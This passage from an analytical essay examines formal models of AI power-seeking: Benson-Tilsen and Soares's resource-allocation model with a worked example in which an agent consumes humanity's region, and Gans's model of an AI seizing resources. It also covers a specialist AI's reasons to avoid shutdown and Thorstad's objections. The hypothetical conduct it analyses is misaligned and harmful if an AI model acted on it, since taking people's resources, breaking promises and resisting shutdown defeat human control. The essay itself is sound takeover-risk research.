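The right elements also have to be available. Ellery considers the Moon an ideal manufacturing base for a visiting replicator and argues that the replicator could build a nuclear reactor there from lunar resources. His example is the Magnox, an early British reactor that ran on natural uranium, so the replicator wouldn't need an enrichment plant. But Magnox reactors contained a lot of graphite, and carbon is scarce on the Moon, so the replicator might have to fetch some from asteroids.

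In 2014, Sandberg called NASA's lunar factory study "ancient by now" and asked for better designs that could get all their materials in an ordinary space environment. Such designs would also give firmer figures for the mass of the first factory and how long it would take to copy itself.

### How fast could automated industry double?

The area of Mercury's collectors would have to grow from one square kilometre to about 4 × 10¹⁶ square kilometres, which takes 55 doublings. To meet the preprint's schedule, it would have to double about every seven months. This rate can be compared with recent estimates for industry on Earth, though they concern different quantities.

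Robot production currently doubles about every three years on average, according to Epoch AI, and can't grow much faster until new factories open. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates from standard data on US industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. The estimate assumes that AI can do the cognitive work humans do and that robots then become widespread.

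*The industrial explosion*, from the research organization Forethought, reaches a similar figure in three stages. AI first directs human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and with present physical technology the robots and factories could reproduce themselves about once a year. In the third stage, very small machines build structures close to the limits of physics. In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling and the limits that natural resources might impose.

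| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Time for 55 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 500 years | Freitas's replicator, if each machine makes one copy at a time | 27,500 years |
| 3 years | current robot production | 165 years |
| 1 year | fully automated industry on Earth | 55 years |
| 1 week | the fast case that Davidson and MacAskill discuss | about 1 year |

None of these rates is likely to stay constant over 55 doublings. Starting from 20 terawatts, humanity's energy use would equal all the sunlight that reaches Earth after 13 doublings. If industry and its energy use doubled every year, industry would have to slow its growth or move into space within about 13 years.

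The estimates for Earth also start with the whole world economy, which makes all its own parts but weighs many billions of tonnes and includes billions of people. A one-year doubling time for that economy is little evidence of whether a small factory on Mercury could copy itself, or how quickly.

Even the slowest row of the table makes little difference for an agent without rivals. By Ord's figures, an agent that waited 27,500 years would lose access to less than a thousandth of a percent of the galaxies it could otherwise reach.

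### Which requirements come from physics?

| Requirement | What physics determines | What the estimate assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Launch energy | 15% of the probe's rest-mass energy at half the speed of light, and about 6 times its rest-mass energy at 99% | launchers that turn half their power into motion |
| Braking fuel | exponential growth as the speed rises relative to the exhaust speed | a working engine with a fast enough exhaust |
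| Solar collectors | the Sun's output and the heat that a surface can radiate | mines and factories that multiply without workers |
| Replicator | the elements it needs must be present at its destination | a light machine that makes all its own parts |

Dust is also a physical constraint, but astronomers haven't measured the larger grains well. Sandberg makes studying these grains his highest priority for further research, because the results would determine whether to shield a probe or send many cheap ones.

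An agent can often adapt to the physical limits by travelling more slowly, sending fewer probes or waiting longer, but these adjustments don't make up for inadequate automation. If a replicator can't make one essential part and has no substitute for it, a complete copy is outside its attainable set. Bacteria make all their own parts at a small scale, and the world economy does so at a large scale with human workers, but neither example proves that an industrial machine could do it alone.

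## Who controls the resources in the long run, according to these models?

Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that a sufficiently powerful agent with no preferences about the region where humans live will strip that region of resources whenever doing so yields more resources than it uses. If the agent does have preferences about the region, it will reshape the region to fit those preferences. In either case, people get what they want only if the agent's utility function happens to favor that outcome.

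Frank Tipler objected that space is so rich in resources that a powerful system would have no reason to compete with humans for Earth's. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an agent able to harvest the asteroid belt can harvest Earth as well, so anyone who expects it to spare Earth has to show that also taking Earth's resources would use up more than it yields. They find this hard to believe because each square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds about 100 million joules in living matter, and humans already extract a surplus from both.

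This reply is convincing for an agent that doesn't care at all what happens to humans, but less so for one that cares a little. Earth intercepts only about one part in 2 billion of the Sun's light. An agent that already collected the rest would gain almost nothing by taking Earth's share, so even a slight preference for leaving people alone could outweigh the gain. But to collect the rest, an agent first needs launchers, factories and fuel, which it has to make from whatever is within reach.

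### A human region of four bits

In the 12-bit example, the home region has 12 bits and the locked distant region has 20, all at 0, and the agent wants 1s only at home. If we add a human region with 4 bits, the agent can burn them from the first step. The region's weight is 0, so the agent is indifferent to what happens there.

If the agent stays at home, it burns the 4 human bits and uses the energy to change 4 home bits. It then burns 4 of the other 8 home bits to change the last 4, for a utility of 8. If it opens the distant region, it does best to burn human bits before home bits to do so, because every home bit it burns means one fewer 1 at the end.

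| Opening cost | Best utility if it spares the human region | Best utility if it doesn't | Human bits it has to burn | Gain from burning them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 11 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 7 | 11 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 6 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 or more | 6 | 8 | 4 | 2 |

At opening costs of 4 or more, the agent burns all 4 bits of the human region whether or not it expands. It expands at costs up to 7 and stays at home above 8. At exactly 8, the two plans tie.

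When opening the distant region takes less energy, the agent has to burn only enough human bits to open it, because the distant bits then supply all the energy it needs. It could burn the other human bits without losing anything, and a slightly impatient agent would burn one more. For example, if opening the region takes the energy of two human bits, the agent can finish in 15 steps instead of 16 by burning a third while it opens the region.

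A prerequisite that takes more energy can therefore raise the demand on nearby resources. When opening the distant region takes 1 unit of energy, the human region loses one bit, and when it takes 4, the human region loses everything. The last column shows how strongly the agent would have to prefer sparing the human region to leave it alone. This preference would have to be strongest when opening the distant region takes 4 to 6 units, because expansion is still worthwhile but uses a lot of local energy. Making expansion impossible doesn't protect the human region either, because the agent then needs the 4 bits at home.

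These results depend on the agent having a goal it can complete. Suppose the home region had 40 bits at 0 instead of 12. The agent would then never have enough energy, and burning the human region would let it make 2 more 1s at any opening cost, including zero. Tipler's argument from abundance fails for such an agent, because it can use everything it finds. (Benson-Tilsen and Soares's own result, that the agent burns all or all but one of the bits in an indifferent region, assumes that it cares about every other region. The example has a second indifferent region full of spare fuel, so their result doesn't apply.)

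The outcome also depends on the agent's other supplies. If it started with 4 units of energy, it could meet an opening requirement of 4 without touching the human region, and a requirement of 6 by burning only 2 human bits. The people in the example are therefore in most danger when their region holds the only spare fuel nearby.

### What is a prerequisite worth to its owner?

People may also own something the agent needs. In a version of the example without the 4 human bits, people hold a permit that opens the distant region without using energy. If the agent has no other way in, it can reach a utility of 12 with the permit and 6 without it. It would therefore trade up to 6 home bits for the permit, letting the owners arrange those bits as they like, though at exactly 6 it gains nothing from the trade.

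If the agent can open the region itself for 3 units of energy, it can reach 9 without the permit, so it won't pay more than 3 bits for it. If it can seize the permit for 1 unit, it won't pay more than 1. The most an owner can charge is the smallest of three amounts: what the agent gains from the prerequisite, what it would spend making a substitute, and what it would spend taking the prerequisite by force.

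The owners' bargaining power ends once the region is open, because the agent has no further use for the permit. They need to receive whatever they trade the permit for before then, because an agent that promises to hand over 6 home bits afterwards will do better to break the promise unless someone can enforce it. A reusable pass that the owners rent out one step at a time would give them bargaining power for as long as the agent needed it.

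The same applies to a factory in space that imports computer chips from Earth. The supplier has bargaining power until the factory can make its own chips or do without them. That could happen sooner than expected if the supplier has overlooked a crude substitute like the clay furnace.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares draw a similar conclusion about trade in general. They expect agents to trade and cooperate only as long as this gains them more than force or other means would. They agree with Mark Waser that cooperation is useful for most goals, provided that trade is the easiest way to get resources from people. They think it is reasonable to assume this until a machine becomes much more powerful than humanity as a whole. A machine with what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody could stop it, would rearrange the human region if it could get far more that way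 than by trading with it.

This is a plausible extension of the model, but a model with only one agent can't represent owners bargaining, forming a cartel, retaliating, or destroying the permit to stop a thief from using it.

### When expanding agents meet

If several agents expand, a prerequisite can also affect who arrives first. Ignoring the expansion of space, suppose two agents start 1 billion light years apart and expand at half the speed of light. If one leaves 100 million years before the other, they meet 525 million light years from its home, only 25 million past the midpoint. But if it leaves more than 2 billion years earlier, it reaches its rival's home before the rival sets out.

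The value of a head start therefore depends on how long it takes to travel between the rivals. If two agents are 10 light years apart and travel at 1 percent of the speed of light, the journey between them takes 1,000 years, so one of them can lose everything if a prerequisite delays it by that long. For two agents on the same planet, a much shorter delay could be decisive.

In Olson's simulations, the first-mover advantage of several hundred times the volume comes from comparing civilizations that appear billions of years apart. Speed also matters. In his equations, the share of space a type of civilization controls depends on how often it appears multiplied by the cube of its expansion speed, so a type that expands at a tenth of the speed has to appear 1,000 times as often to control the same share. In one scenario, civilizations that expand at 50 percent of the speed of light compete with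 others that expand at 1 percent but are 100,000 times as common. If neither type delayed before using new matter, the slow type would need to be 125,000 times as common to control an equal share, so it falls slightly short.

This reason to expect expansion differs from the one given by the instrumental convergence thesis. Even if most civilizations or artificial agents chose not to expand, the few that expanded quickly would end up with nearly all the resources. Olson notes that such expansion could begin by accident, if someone switched on a self-improving AI with a crude goal and inadequate safeguards. The AI might have no reason to stop at the edge of its galaxy.

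Olson assumes that once a civilization has settled a region and put its matter to use, no other civilization takes it over. He expects every expanding civilization to reach the limits of technology quickly, so a late arrival is never far more advanced than the occupants. If that expectation is wrong, or if attackers have a large advantage over defenders with equal technology, arriving first is worth much less.

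### Investing in technology and power

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) starts from the opposite assumption, that a stronger agent can take everything a weaker one owns. This assumption comes from the "jungle economy" of Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, in which agents are ranked by strength, force uses up no resources, and the weak can't form alliances.

In his model, each human has a strength s between 0 and 1 and owns f(s) units of resources. An AI that aims to make paperclips joins them. If the AI is stronger than every human and could always make more paperclips with more resources, it takes everything. If it has no use for resources beyond a certain amount, some are left for the humans.

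A paperclip factory can't normally use all the resources in the world, since it needs only a few kinds of metal and some machinery. Gans therefore lets the AI invest θ units in technology that allows it to extract r(θ) units in total. It keeps r(θ) − θ for making paperclips, so it invests until the last unit spent on technology yields just one more unit of resources. For example, if r(θ) = 20√θ, the AI invests 100 units, extracts 200 and has 100 left. If the world contained only 150 units, the AI would invest about 56, just enough to extract them all.

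Power requires investment too, because a newly built AI has a strength of 0. If reaching strength y uses up C(y) units, the AI chooses y to maximize

∫₀^y f(s) ds − C(y)

The integral is the total owned by everyone weaker than y. Suppose resources are spread evenly, with f(s) = 1 for everyone. If C(y) = y²/4, each increase in strength gains the AI more resources than it uses, so the AI becomes stronger than everyone and takes everything. Reaching that strength uses a quarter of the world's resources, and the AI keeps the other three-quarters. If C(y) = y², the AI stops at a strength of 0.5, because dominating anyone stronger would use more resources than it gained, and the stronger half of humanity keeps what it has.

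The AI also needs resources taken from weaker people before it can build the power to take them from stronger ones. Gans points out that the first step must therefore require no resources. If it took a fixed 0.1 units, an AI that owned nothing could never begin, even though the complete climb would leave it with 0.65. It would be like the agent that needs a smelter to make metal and metal to make a smelter. Gans notes that philosophers usually expect an AI to get its first resources by persuading people or trading services with them, and a loan would also be enough.

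### Would an AI trust a more powerful AI?

So far, Gans's model supports the fear that an AI could take over. His main argument is that the AI might choose not to, because gaining power would give it a control problem of its own. People face a control problem when they switch on an AI that is stronger than they are, has different interests, and wants more resources than they and everyone weaker than them own combined. An AI that switches on a second AI could be in the same position.

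Gans makes two assumptions about how an AI improves:

- It can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specialized goals.
- To increase its power, it has to employ an AI that specializes in accumulating power.

The power specialist would be stronger than the paperclip AI and would want all its resources. The paperclip AI foresees that switching on the specialist would leave nothing for paperclips, so it keeps the specialist off. It will still employ an AI that specializes in research, because a research AI has no power and the paperclip AI can withhold resources from it. The research AI won't switch on a power specialist either, because that would leave nothing for research. Gans concludes that such AIs would get resources only through voluntary trade, so a paperclip AI couldn't make people worse off.

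Gans considers two objections. First, the paperclip AI might give the specialist the goal of collecting resources and handing them over. He answers that the specialist could never be completely sure it had finished. Since being switched off might be irreversible, it would have reason to keep running and gathering more power in case it was still needed, and this would use resources that the paperclip AI wanted.

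The second, more serious objection is that an AI that can increase its own power while keeping its original goal doesn't need a specialist, so the takeover result holds again. Gans accepts this and says his paper can't settle whether such an AI is possible. He presents his result as a set of conditions that would be somewhat reassuring if true, not as a reason for complacency.

Even if the two assumptions hold, the result depends on the specialist being certain to take everything. Suppose the paperclip AI has 1 unit of resources and could get 1,000 from a loyal specialist and nothing from a disloyal one. If it maximizes the expected number of paperclips, and each unit of resources makes the same number, it should switch the specialist on whenever the chance of loyalty is more than 1 in 1,000. Gans's argument is therefore weakest where the possible gain is largest, such as when the AI would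 otherwise stay on one planet.

The argument could still apply to expansion into space. An agent that sends a replicator to another star system creates a potential rival that it can't supervise. The replicator might keep energy that the agent wants sent home. The agent has much less to fear if it only wants paperclips, wherever they are, and the replicator shares that goal.

### Thorstad's objections to the model

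Thorstad (2024) argues that the case for catastrophic risk needs more than the claim that many agents would find power useful, or even that many would pursue it. They would have to pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity, and he argues that the Regional Allocation Model doesn't establish this. He says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

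He finds the theorems about indifferent agents plausible but unsurprising, since we already knew that an agent indifferent to people won't treat them well. As an example, he says he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them every morning. The third theorem, about agents that do care, concerns a trade-off between regions. Philosophers have long debated such trade-offs and proposed many ways to block the worst of them, such as absolute prohibitions, extra weight for the worst off, and upper limits on utility.

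Benson-Tilsen and Soares never claimed that their theorems were surprising, and some of these remedies are weaker than they look. The utility of the agent in the 4-bit example is already capped at twelve 1s, yet the agent still burns the whole human region at opening costs of 4 or more. A prohibition would work better. If each burned human bit reduced the agent's utility by 1,000, the agent would leave all four alone at any opening cost. But because the model allows such a utility function, Thorstad's objection still holds in one important respect. The theorems describe what an agent without the prohibition would do, but they don't show that an agent is likely to lack one.

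#### Who sets the weight?

Thorstad also objects that the weight of the human region is simply stipulated. Designers would presumably choose this weight, and they could easily make it large. The agent would then move resources into the human region instead of out of it.

Giving the human region a large weight isn't enough to make the agent leave it alone. Suppose the region's four bits read 0110 and the people there want them to stay that way. An agent that gives the region a weight of 0 may burn all four bits, while one that gives it a large weight changes them to 1111, and a larger weight gives it more reason to change the two 0s. This is what Benson-Tilsen and Soares mean when they say that the agent doesn't leave the human region alone whatever its values are.

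A designer who knew the pattern could reward the agent for matching 0110, which the general model allows although the Bit Universe doesn't. Real human preferences are much harder to write down. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say they are complicated and independent of the agent's preferences, but Thorstad correctly objects that the theorems don't support this. An agent might also learn what people want without anyone writing it down. So the reply rebuts the suggestion that a large weight would be enough, but it doesn't show that designers will fail to find a suitable goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares recommend either looking for one or avoiding powerful agents that maximize a utility function.

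Thorstad also suggests some simpler technical fixes. The agent could estimate the probability γ that people would judge an act not to be morally catastrophic, and multiply the act's utility by γ or γ². Or it could ignore any act for which γ is too low. The multiplying versions can fail when the stakes are very large. If an act has a γ of 0.01 but would achieve 1,000 times as much as an act that people are certain to find acceptable, it still scores 10 times as much when multiplied by γ. Multiplied by γ², it scores only a tenth as much, but an act that achieved a million times as much would still score 100 times as much. A minimum value of γ avoids this problem but still relies on the agent's estimates being accurate, and an agent that searches through many plans is likely to find some whose γ it has overestimated.

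#### How far would an agent go?

Perhaps Thorstad's most important objection is that the model gives no reason to expect agents to pursue power to a catastrophic degree. Most people, for example, want some money, but very few try to take over the world.

The 4-bit example suggests that an agent with a modest goal can still be catastrophic for people if their resources happen to be the ones it needs first. At an opening cost of 4, the agent needs only 12 of the 20 distant bits and can leave the other 8 untouched, yet it destroys the whole human region on the way. Whether the outcome is catastrophic for people depends on how much they have and how useful it is to the agent.

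If sparing Earth delayed an agent's departure by 1,000 years, then on Ord's figures it would lose about 3,000 of the 20 billion galaxies it could otherwise reach. An agent that valued Earth no more than a typical galaxy wouldn't wait, but one that gave Earth a millionth of its total concern would wait, because 3,000 galaxies are less than a millionth of the 20 billion.

Thorstad is wrong if he means that only an agent seeking total control could cause a catastrophe. But he is right that the model doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is, because that depends on how many agents would care too little about people to spare them. We can't get this number from theorems about randomly chosen goals either, and Tarsney concludes that the claim they support might be of limited use for prediction.

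#### How misaligned would agents have to be?

The formal part of Thorstad's 2026 paper is about Turner and colleagues' model, and the informal part addresses this gap. People who expect a catastrophe often argue that developers will deploy misaligned agents, meaning agents whose goals are undesirable from a human perspective. Thorstad replies that slight misalignment isn't enough for a catastrophe. An agent that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but hardly dangerous.

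He describes two kinds of misalignment that could be severe enough. In "catastrophic underweighting", an agent gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering humanity, as the agent in the 4-bit example does by giving the human region no weight. In "rapid swamping", an agent values some other goal so much that an achievable amount of success outweighs that harm. An agent that values every galaxy as much as Earth has this problem.

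There is evidence that training can produce unintended goals. In one experiment, an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys for their own sake, and ignored the chests when there were plenty of keys. Thorstad responds that many such examples involve very simple systems, and that language models understand instructions and morality much better. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

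The exchange shows that the model could recognize an obviously terrible plan when someone described it. It is weak evidence about what an agent would do during a long task in which sparing people made success harder and the agent had to notice the harm itself. Thorstad offers the exchange only as an illustration, and his argument doesn't depend on it. He needs to show only that his opponents haven't established that advanced agents will be dangerous, not that these agents will be safe.

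He also takes Gallow's results on random desires to show, more generally, that we can't derive strong conclusions about agents' behavior without substantial assumptions about what motivates them, how they learn and how people train them. This applies to the Regional Allocation Model as much as to Turner and colleagues'. In the 4-bit example, the agent burns the human region because the modeller gave that region a weight of 0, and we could only know whether that choice is reasonable from evidence about real agents.
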